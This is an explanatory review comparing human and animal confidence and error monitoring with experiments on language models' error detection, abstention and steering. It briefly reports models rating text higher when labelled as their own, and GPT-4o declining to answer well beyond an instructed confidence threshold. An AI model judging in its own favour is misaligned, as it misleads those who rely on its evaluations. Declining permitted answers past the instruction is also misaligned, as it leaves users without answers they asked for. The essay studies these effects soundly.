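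The division is not always this clear. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* found that the ERN also tended to be larger for errors people noticed. But in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) studied seven patients with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate. The patients could still report their errors even though their rapid monitoring was impaired. People therefore seem able to notice an error without a normal early signal.

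### Evidence that arrives after the choice

When someone makes a hasty decision and presses a button, their brain is still processing what they saw. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that acts before all the votes are in. The remaining evidence will usually favour the other option if the choice was wrong and confirm the choice if it was right. This explains why people detect fewer of their errors when the stimulus is very brief.

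*Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* (Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy, 2021) argues that the Pe is the running total of this later evidence. In one experiment it reviews, people pressed a second button as soon as they realised they had made an error. The Pe rose faster when they noticed sooner, but it reached the same height just before the press, as expected if people report an error once the total reaches a threshold. When people in another experiment had an incentive to report errors more cautiously, the Pe on reported errors was larger, which fits a higher threshold.

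In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes that doctors had implanted in people with epilepsy. The patients reported the direction of moving dots by steering a mouse towards one of two targets, and changed course on about 10 percent of trials. For 13 of 15 patients, a model fit the data better if it included evidence accumulation after the mouse started to move. Activity in the insula, a deep fold of the cortex, also varied with confidence after that point. The dots stayed on the screen, though, so the patients could gather new evidence as well as finish processing what they had already seen.

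Desender and colleagues describe two ways evidence could continue to accumulate. The brain might keep weighing left against right, or it might start a separate tally of whether the choice was correct, which could also draw on other clues, such as how long the decision took. They favour a separate tally for the Pe, because the Pe rises with evidence of an error whichever option the person chose. In their simulations, however, both methods detected errors equally well, so researchers cannot use how often people catch their mistakes to tell which method the brain uses.

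### Judging one's own choices and a computer's

If error detection depends on having made the decision, people should judge their own choices better than someone else's. Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2020) tested this with 20 volunteers in *Disentangling the origins of confidence in speeded perceptual judgments through multimodal imaging*. Two groups of dots appeared for 60 milliseconds, and the volunteers quickly chose the group with more dots, then rated their confidence from "sure error" to "sure correct". On other trials, they watched a picture of a hand make the choice and rated their confidence in that choice. The observed choices had the same timing and accuracy as their own.

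People were slightly better at judging their own choices than ones they observed, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.90. The advantage disappeared in a follow-up experiment that gave them up to 1.5 seconds to respond instead of half a second. Brain activity related to confidence appeared 68 milliseconds after people's own responses and at least 200 milliseconds after observed ones, partly because people had to see the hand first.

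Pereira and colleagues explain the small difference with a model in which evidence continues to accumulate after the choice. In this model, an observer silently makes their own decision and reverses their confidence if the hand they are watching chooses the other side, so someone 90 percent sure of "left" would have 10 percent confidence in an observed "right". Only a choice the person makes themselves is tied to the state of their evidence at that moment. The model reproduced the difference, but nobody can measure whether the silent decisions were as accurate as the open ones.

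### Gemma checks its own answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied whether the post-answer state, which influences a model's stated confidence, also helps it find mistakes. They asked Gemma 3 27B to give short answers to 7,227 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection and rate its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, they showed it the question and its answer again and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". Finally, they showed it its verdict and had it answer the question a second time.

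The model used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so any improvement in its second answer had to come from the change in the prompt or the further processing it led to.

Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent to 79.2 percent. This gain may not come entirely from error detection, because the prompt for the first answer forbade reasoning, while the second answers often included some, and that reasoning could have helped the model find the right answer.

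Gemma labeled 98 percent of its right answers as correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would flag as wrong about 78 of its 245 wrong answers and 15 of its 755 right ones. About 84 percent of the flagged answers would be wrong, so a flag is quite informative. It is much more informative than a "correct" label, which raises the chance that an answer is right only from 75.5 percent to about 82 percent.

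### Errors in the model's own voice

The team also showed Gemma wrong answers written by another model, calling each one "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer". Across the test's 1,929 questions, Gemma endorsed 59 percent of its own wrong answers, 31 percent of plausible substitutes, 11 percent of clearly wrong ones and 2 percent of unrelated ones. These rates don't show that Gemma favours its own answers, because its own errors came only from questions it got wrong, while the substitutes also appeared on the many questions it had answered correctly, where they were easier to reject.

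Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made a fairer comparison by placing exactly the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The score is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model that recovers from 80 percent of errors in the user's message but only 40 percent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 50 percent. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3 percent, so the models were often able to correct errors that they otherwise left uncorrected.

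People judged their own quick choices slightly more accurately than choices they observed, whereas these models did much worse with errors in their own replies than with users' errors. Tsui attributes this to training examples that rarely show a speaker correcting themselves, and found far more corrections in the data used to train reasoning models. The position of the error may matter too, because a model starts a new reply after a user's error but has to continue the same reply after its own. Labels also affected newer models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), where all ten models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another's.

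### Predicting the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues then examined how the errors Gemma marks as wrong differ from those it marks as correct. Among its wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted Gemma's verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence predicted it with an AUROC of 0.74, and a probe of the post-answer state at layer 30 reached 0.96. These figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is right.

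The table gives results from a second analysis in the same study, and its figures for token probability and stated confidence differ slightly from those in the first. For predicting revisions, the combined measures include the strength of the verdict, and for predicting verdicts on all answers, they include whether the first answer was right.

| What the signal predicts | Token probability | Stated confidence | Combined measures | Probe |
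|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Verdict, wrong answers | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether a wrong answer changes | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The post-answer state comes before the instruction to verify, so the model has largely prepared its verdict before it processes that instruction. But the comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe reads the same run that produces the verdict, while the stated confidence comes from an earlier run with a different prompt.

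Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has more information about its accuracy than it expresses. The probe's success at predicting verdicts does not establish this, because the verdicts are often wrong. A signal that matched Gemma's yes-or-no verdict exactly would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only (0.98 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.65, below the 0.74 for its stated confidence. The probe's score is graded, so it might do better, but it correlated with the strength of the verdict at 0.91 and with correctness at only 0.46.

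A model can also judge whether a solution is correct without working out the answer itself. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found that small models detect arithmetic errors largely through attention heads that check whether the numbers in a solution match. These heads could therefore miss an error that is repeated consistently.

### Predicting which revisions succeed

Gemma changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27 percent of those it had endorsed, for a total of 856 changed answers. About a third of these became right, whether or not Gemma had flagged them. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict helped predict whether Gemma would change a wrong answer, but not whether the new answer would be right.

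The probe predicted success only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61. The combined behavioural measures scored 0.48, but a score below 0.5 here only reflects noise, so it is fairer to compare the probe with chance. A regression using only the words and lengths of the questions and answers scored 0.585 when predicting whether second answers were correct. Kumaran and colleagues call this near chance, but do not specify whether the regression covers the same 856 cases. If it does, the probe's advantage over it is very small.

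The probe did better in other tests, reaching 0.81 to 0.86 for the substitute answers and 0.86 on a task in which Gemma labelled how two statements relate. With the substitutes, however, successful revision depends largely on whether the model could answer correctly in the first place, so the probe may partly detect how accurate the model is on the topic. Probes for successful revision also performed close to chance when the team trained them on one task and tested them on the other, so there is little sign of a general signal that the model can fix an error.

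### Patching and ablation

To test what the verdict depends on, Kumaran and colleagues used a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

where z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. If the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is zero.

On 1,000 questions, Gemma's sensitivity (d′) was 1.17. It fell to 0.09 when the team averaged out the answer's tokens, as in their earlier patching experiment. Restoring the post-answer state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74 percent of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from it.

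The post-answer state is therefore enough to restore most of the model's error detection, but it isn't necessary, since ablating it alone changed d′ by at most 0.06. Ablating the answer's last token reduced d′ to 0.82 at layer 27, and ablating both reduced it to 0.31, so the two positions seem to carry overlapping information. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

These tests do not show whether the post-answer state contributes an evaluation of the answer or only its content. The team addressed this for stated confidence by swapping post-answer states, but did not do so in the error detection experiments.

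### A second evaluation or a second look

Kumaran and colleagues argue that these results support a second-order account, because a first-order system could never conclude that its own answer is wrong. That is true when there are only two options, but not for open-ended questions. If the best answer has a probability of 0.3 and many other answers share the rest, a first-order system can conclude that its answer is probably wrong, even though no other answer is more likely.

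A stronger argument is that token probabilities do not predict which errors Gemma flags. But token probability is a rough measure of first-order confidence in free text, and it comes from a different run than the verdict. A more direct test would check whether adding the post-answer state to token probabilities improves predictions of correctness, but Kumaran and colleagues do not report one.

Researchers have compared a model's evaluation of its own answer to recognition rather than recall. Someone may be unable to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Similarly, the model generates its answer from the question, but when it checks the answer, it can compare the answer with the question.

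Rereading also gives the model another pass over the question, much as a person's brain keeps processing a stimulus after they press a button. The model receives no new facts, but it may draw on knowledge that did not affect its first answer. On this view, the model could catch errors on the second pass because the first was incomplete, without needing a separate system for judging answers.

Models, like people, can correct errors without reporting them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of several models as they solved school mathematics problems. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, the models left the mistake in place but still gave the right final answer. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6 percent. When a model does not mention an error, that is therefore weak evidence that the error affected its answer.

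## Acting on confidence: waiting, opting out and abstaining

Confidence can guide behaviour before anyone knows whether a choice was right. After choosing, a rat can wait for a reward or leave and start a new trial, and a language model can give its answer or withhold it. In the simplest theory of both, the animal or model compares its confidence with a threshold.

### How long a rat should wait

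Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to sort mixtures of two smells by moving to a port on the left or the right. Water arrived at an unpredictable time between half a second and eight seconds after a correct choice. Nothing happened after a wrong choice, so the rat had to decide when to give up. They also withheld the water after 10 to 15 percent of correct choices so they could measure how long a rat would wait when it was right.

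The longer a rat waits without getting water, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly. Suppose the rat starts with confidence C, and the delays after correct choices follow an exponential distribution with a time constant τ of 1.5 seconds. Leaving aside the half-second minimum, the probability that the rat was right, given no water after t seconds, is

P(correct | no water by t) = C e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−t/τ))

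For a rat that starts with a confidence of 0.9, this falls to 0.55 after three seconds. The expected rate of reward from staying is this probability divided by τ. The rat should leave when that rate drops below κ, the average rate it can earn by moving on to new trials. Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

t = τ × [ln(C / (1 − C)) + ln((1 − κτ) / κτ)]

If κτ is 0.2, the rat should leave once the probability that it was right has fallen to 0.2. That takes 2.7 seconds if its initial confidence was 0.6 and 5.4 seconds if it was 0.9. The best waiting time increases linearly with the log-odds of being correct, ln(C / (1 − C)). In a two-option question, the difference between a language model's answer logits equals these log-odds if its answer probabilities are calibrated.

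Lak and colleagues estimated the noise in each rat's sense of smell from its choices, and κ from its overall distribution of waiting times. For mixtures of intermediate difficulty, the rats were more accurate when they waited longer. Over all trials, accuracy rose with waiting time from chance to nearly perfect. Waiting times also showed the folded X.

A rat that based its waiting on the raw distance of the evidence from the boundary could produce much the same waiting times, so Lak and colleagues go too far in concluding that only a model that includes the probability of being correct could explain them. The experiment that followed, though, depends only on waiting time tracking confidence in some form.

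### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

The researchers implanted thin tubes in nine rats and used them to deliver muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. In four of the rats, the tubes reached the intended part of the orbitofrontal cortex. These four received muscimol every other day, and salt water or no injection on the days between.

Silencing the area did not change how accurately the four rats sorted the smells or how long they waited on average. But they waited less after correct choices and longer after errors, so the difference in accuracy between long and short waits almost disappeared.

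This pattern rules out several simpler explanations. If muscimol had made the rats impatient, they would have waited less after errors too. If it had only made their waiting more erratic, the difference between their average waits after correct choices and after errors would have stayed the same. The rats also moved between ports at the same speed, so a problem with movement is unlikely.

The other five rats served as a check on whether the tubes' location mattered. In two, the tubes extended into the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and muscimol made the rats less accurate. In the other three, the tubes lay outside the target area, and muscimol affected neither accuracy nor the pattern of waiting. The groups are small, but the main effect appeared in each of the four rats, over more than 11,000 trials with muscimol.

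The orbitofrontal cortex seems to influence patience more generally. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* reports that stimulating the area's serotonin inputs promotes waiting. A general loss of patience cannot explain the result in Lak's rats, but the area may well do more than signal confidence in a choice already made.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* (Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. Mice listened for a change in a sound and responded later during periods when the sounds were less reliable guides to reward. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex reduced this adjustment. In this task the mice waited before responding, so the area may help animals adjust their timing to the reliability of evidence in general, including evidence about their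 own choices.

The inactivation shows that the rats could make accurate choices without the orbitofrontal cortex but needed it to base their waiting on confidence. It doesn't show where the brain computes confidence. Lak and colleagues think the areas that make the choice probably also compute confidence and send it to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, the finding would be compatible with a first-order account.

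### Patience and confidence

In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, rats judged whether a noisy striped patch was horizontal or vertical, then waited for a possible reward. The researchers had used a virus to give neurons in one of two brain areas an artificial receptor, so that a drug would inhibit them. The two areas were the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people monitor errors, and the basolateral amygdala, part of a deeper structure involved in learning about rewards.

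Normally, the rats waited about 1.9 seconds longer for each step up in the patch's clarity. When the researchers inhibited the amygdala, the rats waited 4.6 seconds less on average, but still waited about 1.6 seconds longer per step. Inhibiting the cingulate cortex lengthened the average wait by 3.5 seconds and almost removed the effect of clarity, although a smaller effect remained after correct choices. Neither treatment changed accuracy or reaction time.

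| Silenced area | Accuracy of choices | Average wait | Link between waiting and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Unchanged | 3.5 seconds longer | Weaker |
| Basolateral amygdala | Unchanged | 4.6 seconds shorter | Preserved |

The study also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well waiting time separates right choices from wrong ones, relative to how well the rat can tell the stimuli apart. Inhibiting the cingulate cortex lowered it by 0.24, while inhibiting the amygdala did not change it significantly. This suggests that the cingulate cortex contributes to confidence or its use, while the amygdala affects how long rats wait regardless of their confidence.

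In the formula for the best waiting time, subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds of being correct has exactly the same effect as raising κ, the value of moving on. So a rat whose confidence, in log-odds, fell by the same amount on every trial would have the same waiting times as one that had become less patient. Impatience is the more natural explanation for the amygdala result, because other research links the area to impulsive choice, but waiting times alone cannot establish it.

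Confidence also affected how quickly the rats learned a new rule. The researchers reversed the original rule, so that a horizontal patch now meant the opposite side, and trained each rat on one kind of patch. They chose the patches so that two groups had been equally accurate before the reversal, but one had waited longer, indicating greater confidence. The more confident group learned the new rule faster, though both groups ended at the same level. Inhibiting either area removed this advantage. The amygdala seems to matter for using confidence in learning, even though the rats could still adjust their waiting when it was inhibited.

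### Abstention and the implicit threshold

Lak and colleagues argue that opting out is weaker evidence of confidence than waiting. In the sure-bet task, a monkey could take the guaranteed juice whenever its attention lapsed, and when it does, it makes no other choice that a researcher could check. More opting out could also mean that the animal has become less willing to take risks.

The same problem arises with language models, because a model that abstains also gives no other answer. Kumaran and colleagues dealt with part of it by asking every question more than once. In Phase 1, the model had to pick one of four answers. Phase 2 added the option to decline. Phase 3 repeated this while the team steered the model, and in Phase 4 the prompt specified how confident the model should be before answering. The team measured confidence in Phase 1, when the model could not decline, so the measurement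 could not be a by-product of declining.

They described abstention with the rule

P(abstain) = σ((θ − C) / s)

where C is the model's answer-probability confidence after temperature scaling, θ is the threshold, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At C = θ, the model abstains half the time. The number s sets how gradual the change is around that point. Kumaran and colleagues call it the policy temperature, but it is unrelated to temperature scaling.

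For GPT-4o in Phase 2, the estimated θ was about 77 percent and the estimated s was about 20 percentage points. This threshold is soft, so under the rule GPT-4o would still decline 27 percent of questions at 97 percent confidence and answer 27 percent at 57 percent confidence.

The estimate of 77 percent depends on the choice of regression. The paper also gives coefficients for a regression on confidence alone, which imply a threshold of 56 percent. The higher figure fits GPT-4o's behaviour better. The model's confidence was well calibrated, so its average confidence must have been close to its Phase 1 accuracy of 64 percent. With a threshold of 56 percent, it should have answered most of the questions, but it declined more than half.

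The table compares the four models in the main analysis. Accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the paper's counts of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions. The paper's own accuracy figures for Gemma and Qwen are slightly higher and do not match those counts.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions declined | Accuracy of answers given | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
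| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

Declining to answer improved accuracy only modestly. GPT-4o got 637 of 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. In Phase 2, when it could decline, it answered only 434 and got 69 percent of them right. Declining at random would have given about 64 percent, and choosing only questions it would get right would have given 100 percent.

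Confidence was nevertheless the best predictor of which questions GPT-4o declined. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the ease of finding relevant information by search, or any single feature of the question's wording and topic. Adding stated confidence further improved the predictions for all four models. But much of the behaviour remained unexplained. The regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of the share of variance explained) of only 0.11.

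Some of the rest may come from a warning in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. A model could decline because it judged that the right answer was missing, which is not quite the same as being unsure of its own answer. Models also differ in how readily they decline. Kumaran and colleagues tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4 percent of the questions.

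### A threshold in the prompt

In Phase 4, the team instructed the model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. A model that was 80 percent confident and followed the instruction exactly would answer at any threshold below 80 percent and abstain at 80 percent or above.

GPT-4o switched much earlier. According to the fitted model, it abstained half the time when the instructed threshold was

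θ₅₀ = −97.6 + 1.80 × C

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80, this gives −97.6 + 144 = 46.4. GPT-4o was therefore as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46 percent, although its confidence was far above that.

The multiplier of 1.80 favours answering, since each extra point of confidence offsets 1.8 points of instructed threshold, but the constant of −97.6 favours abstaining and has the larger effect at every level of confidence. Even at 100 percent confidence, θ₅₀ is only 82. θ₅₀ is negative when confidence is below about 54 percent, so GPT-4o would usually abstain even with an instructed threshold of zero.

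The transition was also very gradual, with an s of 31 points. At 80 percent confidence, the fitted model abstains 30 percent of the time with a threshold of 20 and 75 percent of the time with a threshold of 80.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats a wrong answer as worse than an unnecessary abstention. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it described abstaining as asking an "oracle" model for advice. If help from an oracle has no downside, asking for it is sensible even at high confidence.

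Alternatively, GPT-4o may follow the threshold exactly but compare it with a number other than C, which is the researchers' estimate after temperature scaling. If the internal estimate that guides abstention were 46 percent whenever C was 80, the behaviour would look the same. This difficulty also arose with the monkeys that gambled more often than they should have.

Other models departed from the instruction in different ways, with multipliers of 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's coefficients give a θ₅₀ of about 96 at a confidence of 80, which means it would answer too readily. Leaving out the term for the question's difficulty gives an almost ideal θ₅₀ of about 76 at the same confidence, but that figure applies only to the hardest questions.

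With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80. The team then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100. As with Qwen's answers about contrast, the wording had a large effect on whether the instructed number changed the model's behavior.

Users therefore can't rely on an instructed confidence threshold to guarantee accuracy. Raising the threshold by 10 points raised the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o gave by only about 1.1 percentage points.

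### Steering Gemma toward answering

Predicting abstention from confidence does not show that confidence causes it. In Phase 3, the team therefore steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt, just before its response. To build the steering vector, they used the margin

m = (probability of the best of the four answers) − (probability of declining)

They contrasted 25 large-margin questions with 25 small-margin ones. As in the steering experiment on stated confidence, Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. The two groups also had a similar mix of options 1 to 4, so the vector should not favour any one option.

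Gemma declined about 28 percent of 500 new questions without steering. It declined 66.5 percent under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0 percent under the strongest steering toward high confidence. These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40, and the effect was largest at layer 31.

Steering Gemma toward high confidence made it answer more questions, but the accuracy of its answers fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give 335 answers under the strongest low-confidence steering, 198 of them right, and 930 under the strongest high-confidence steering, 499 of them right. About 301 of the 595 additional answers, or 51 percent, would therefore be right.

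The team then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a chosen intermediate variable, to study how steering had produced this change. They tested two variables. The first was the shift in confidence, or how much steering changed the margin on each question. The second was the shift in policy, or how much steering changed the chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for 67 percent of the total effect and the shift in policy for 26 percent.

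The analysis also found a direct effect, not through either variable, that was 39 percent as large as the total effect. The three percentages add up to 132, so they are not shares of a whole. This can happen because the analysis uses a logistic regression, where effects do not simply add.

### Confidence or a tendency to answer

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering worked mainly by changing Gemma's confidence. However, the vector may carry a tendency to answer instead of declining, in addition to confidence or in place of it. The large-margin questions used to build the vector had a higher probability of the best answer than the small-margin ones (0.64 against 0.29 on average), but also a lower probability of declining (0.12 against 0.27). Balancing options 1 to 4 does not rule this out, because the vector could still push the model away from option 5.

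Confidence and the threshold are hard to separate because, under the threshold rule, abstention depends only on θ − C. Raising confidence by 10 points therefore has the same effect on abstention as lowering the threshold by 10 points. The mediation analysis is meant to separate them, but it cannot do so with this measure of confidence.

Gemma used greedy decoding, so it declined exactly when option 5 was more probable than each of the other four, that is, when the margin was negative. The mediator is the change in this margin. Anything that makes Gemma switch between answering and declining must change the margin, whether or not it affects Gemma's confidence in its answer.

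For example, in Gemma's unsteered responses, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and declining (option 5) had 0.25, which leaves 0.38 for the other three answers. Suppose steering only halved the weight of option 5 and left the relative weights of the real answers unchanged. The five probabilities must still add up to one, so the best answer would rise to 0.42 and declining would fall to 0.14. The margin between them would grow from 0.12 to 0.28. This would count as a shift in confidence in the analysis, even though Gemma's preference among the real answers had not changed.

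The team's results from Phase 4 support this objection. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence in the same run in which the model could abstain, that confidence almost completely determined whether it did, and the instructed threshold added little. They concluded that this measure already reflected the decision to abstain, so they used confidence from Phase 1 instead. The mediator in Phase 3 has the same weakness, because it comes from runs in which Gemma could abstain.

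There is also direct evidence that something other than measured confidence affects abstention. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations in Phase 1, when declining was not an option, and used them to predict which questions it would decline in Phase 2. After they accounted for answer-probability confidence and stated confidence, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Accounting for the full set of probabilities over the four answers lowered this only to 0.75. The extra information was unrelated to whether the answer was correct, and they do not know what it is.

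A steering vector built from Phase 1 activations would be a better test. It would contrast questions that Gemma answered with high and low confidence when it could not decline, so the vector could not encode a tendency to choose option 5. The team used Phase 2 activations because a steering vector usually works best in the context it came from. If the Phase 1 vector also reduced abstention, the evidence that confidence was the cause would be much stronger.

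So far, steering shows that activity just before the response controls whether Gemma abstains. It is plausible that confidence is the relevant part of this activity, mainly because confidence from Phase 1 predicts abstention in separate runs.

### Why steering before the answer worked

In the experiments on stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues steered the same model at the token just before its answer and found no effect. The token plays a different role in each task, so the two results need not conflict.

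In the multiple-choice task, the model has read all the possible answers by the time it reaches the final colon. It responds with a single token, and it computes the probabilities of options 1 to 5, one of which is to decline, from its state at that colon. Changing this state can therefore change the decision directly, without any later evaluation of a finished answer.

The information needed to compare the answers is also present at this position. A probe there predicted Gemma's answer-probability confidence with an R² of 0.58 and its stated confidence with an R² of 0.39. Probes at the last token of the question, before the options appeared, could predict neither.

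In the free-form task, the model has no list of options when it reaches the colon before its answer. The model's state at the colon produces only the first token of the answer, while the confidence rating depends on its state after the answer.

The final colon of the rating prompt is the closest match to the multiple-choice colon, because the model produces its response directly from each of these positions. Steering was most effective at similar depths for both, at layer 31 for abstention and layers 30 to 35 for the rating.

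This limits what the abstention experiment can show about second-order confidence. A model choosing among four answers and an option to decline is like a monkey choosing among two directions and a sure target, and a first-order signal could be enough for both. Qwen's task with the contrast patches is closer to the rats' waiting, because Qwen had already answered when it decided whether to withhold the answer.

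### What silencing and steering left intact

Lak's rats made a choice on every trial before they waited, so the researchers could measure accuracy across all trials, and it was the same with and without the orbitofrontal cortex. Gemma gives no answer when it abstains, and steering changed how many questions it answered. The drop in accuracy from 59.2 to 53.7 percent may therefore only mean that the additional questions were harder, and it does not show whether steering damaged Gemma's knowledge. A direct check would compare which of the four real answers Gemma ranked highest with and without steering, including on the questions it declined.

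Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex weakened the link between waiting time and confidence without changing the average wait. Steering raised or lowered Gemma's overall rate of abstention, which makes it more like inhibiting the amygdala. A closer counterpart to the orbitofrontal experiment would be an ablation that made Gemma abstain equally often when confident and unconfident, without changing its choice among the four answers or its overall rate of abstention.

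## How people turn private confidence into a report, and the same tests applied to models

In the rating paradigm, people rate their confidence with a number after each choice, which animals cannot do. Raw ratings can be a misleading measure of insight (how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones), because they also reflect people's ability at the task and their habit of giving high or low ratings.

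### Separating insight from ability and habit

Suppose two people judge the direction of moving dots using a decision variable d, which averages +1 or −1 depending on the direction and has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each is right 84 percent of the time, and each bases confidence on |d|. The first says "sure" whenever |d| is above 1, and the second only when |d| is above 2. The correlation between being sure and being right is 0.33 for the first person and 0.18 for the second, even though their evidence and confidence signal are the same. Fleming and Lau warn against such correlations because they depend on how readily a person says "sure".

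*The future of metacognition research* explains that AUROC largely avoids this problem because it uses every possible cut-off on the rating scale. But AUROC can depend heavily on ability. Someone who makes perfect use of |d| has an AUROC of 0.80 if they are right 84 percent of the time, but 0.66 if they are right 69 percent of the time.

Meta-d′ deals with this by expressing insight in the same units as ability. The usual measure of ability in a two-choice task is d′, which Kumaran's team used to score Gemma's error detection. For judgements of direction, it is

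d′ = z(share of rightward trials called "right") − z(share of leftward trials called "right")

where z has the same meaning as before. Someone who is right on 84 percent of trials in each direction has a d′ of z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the ratings the person gave. The ratio meta-d′/d′, called metacognitive efficiency, is 1 when the ratings make full use of the evidence behind the choice and 0 when they have no relation to accuracy.

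| Observer | Accuracy | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at the task, ideal ratings | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Good at the task, poorer insight | 84% | 59% | 36% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weaker at the task, ideal ratings | 69% | 59% | 36% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two observers match each other in how often they say "sure" when right and how often they say it when wrong. The weaker observer's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the evidence allows. The better observer has twice the sensitivity but uses only half of it in the ratings. Real scales have more than two levels, so researchers fit meta-d′ to the whole distribution of ratings on right and wrong trials, as *HMeta-d* describes.

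The ratio has known weaknesses. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* confirms that it rises somewhat when people tend to give high ratings, a bias it should exclude. *Measuring metacognitive performance* finds that it still depends weakly on ability, and that with a typical number of trials the same person can get quite different scores on two occasions. It can also exceed 1 if evidence keeps arriving after the choice. Miyoshi and colleagues still consider it a reasonable interim choice, because a 2023 comparison by Rahnev found no measure with all the desired properties and none clearly better than meta-d′.

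### Prefrontal damage and insight

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, used the ratio to study seven people who had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex in surgery for tumours or epilepsy. The comparison groups were 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. On 200 trials, each person saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. On another 200, they chose which of two words was on a list they had just studied and rated their confidence on the same scale.

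A computer adjusted the difference in dots to keep everyone about 65 percent correct, so equal accuracy alone does not show that the groups were equally able. The groups needed similar differences to reach that level (3.7 dots for the prefrontal patients, 3.9 for the temporal patients and 3.5 for the healthy group), which is better evidence. Their average confidence was also similar, but they differed in how closely confidence followed accuracy from trial to trial.

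| Group | Meta-d′/d′, dots | Meta-d′/d′, words |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage (7) | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage (11) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy (19) | 0.88 | 1.09 |

This is some of the most direct human evidence that brain damage can impair insight into a decision without impairing the decision itself. But seven patients is a small sample, and 200 trials give only a noisy estimate of each patient's ratio. The patients differed clearly from the healthy group, but their difference from the temporal patients was borderline (p = 0.059 in one test and 0.044 in another). Their damage also extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex in ways that varied between patients.

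The sparing of memory is harder to interpret. Fleming and colleagues think it suggests that the brain has partly separate systems for judging perception and memory, though they acknowledge that judging the dots might be more demanding. In monkeys, however, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) found in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* that insight into memory depends on an upper region at the side of the prefrontal cortex but not on the orbitofrontal cortex. Lak's rats did need their orbitofrontal cortex to base how long they waited on their confidence about a smell, so no single area seems to serve every kind of confidence in every species.

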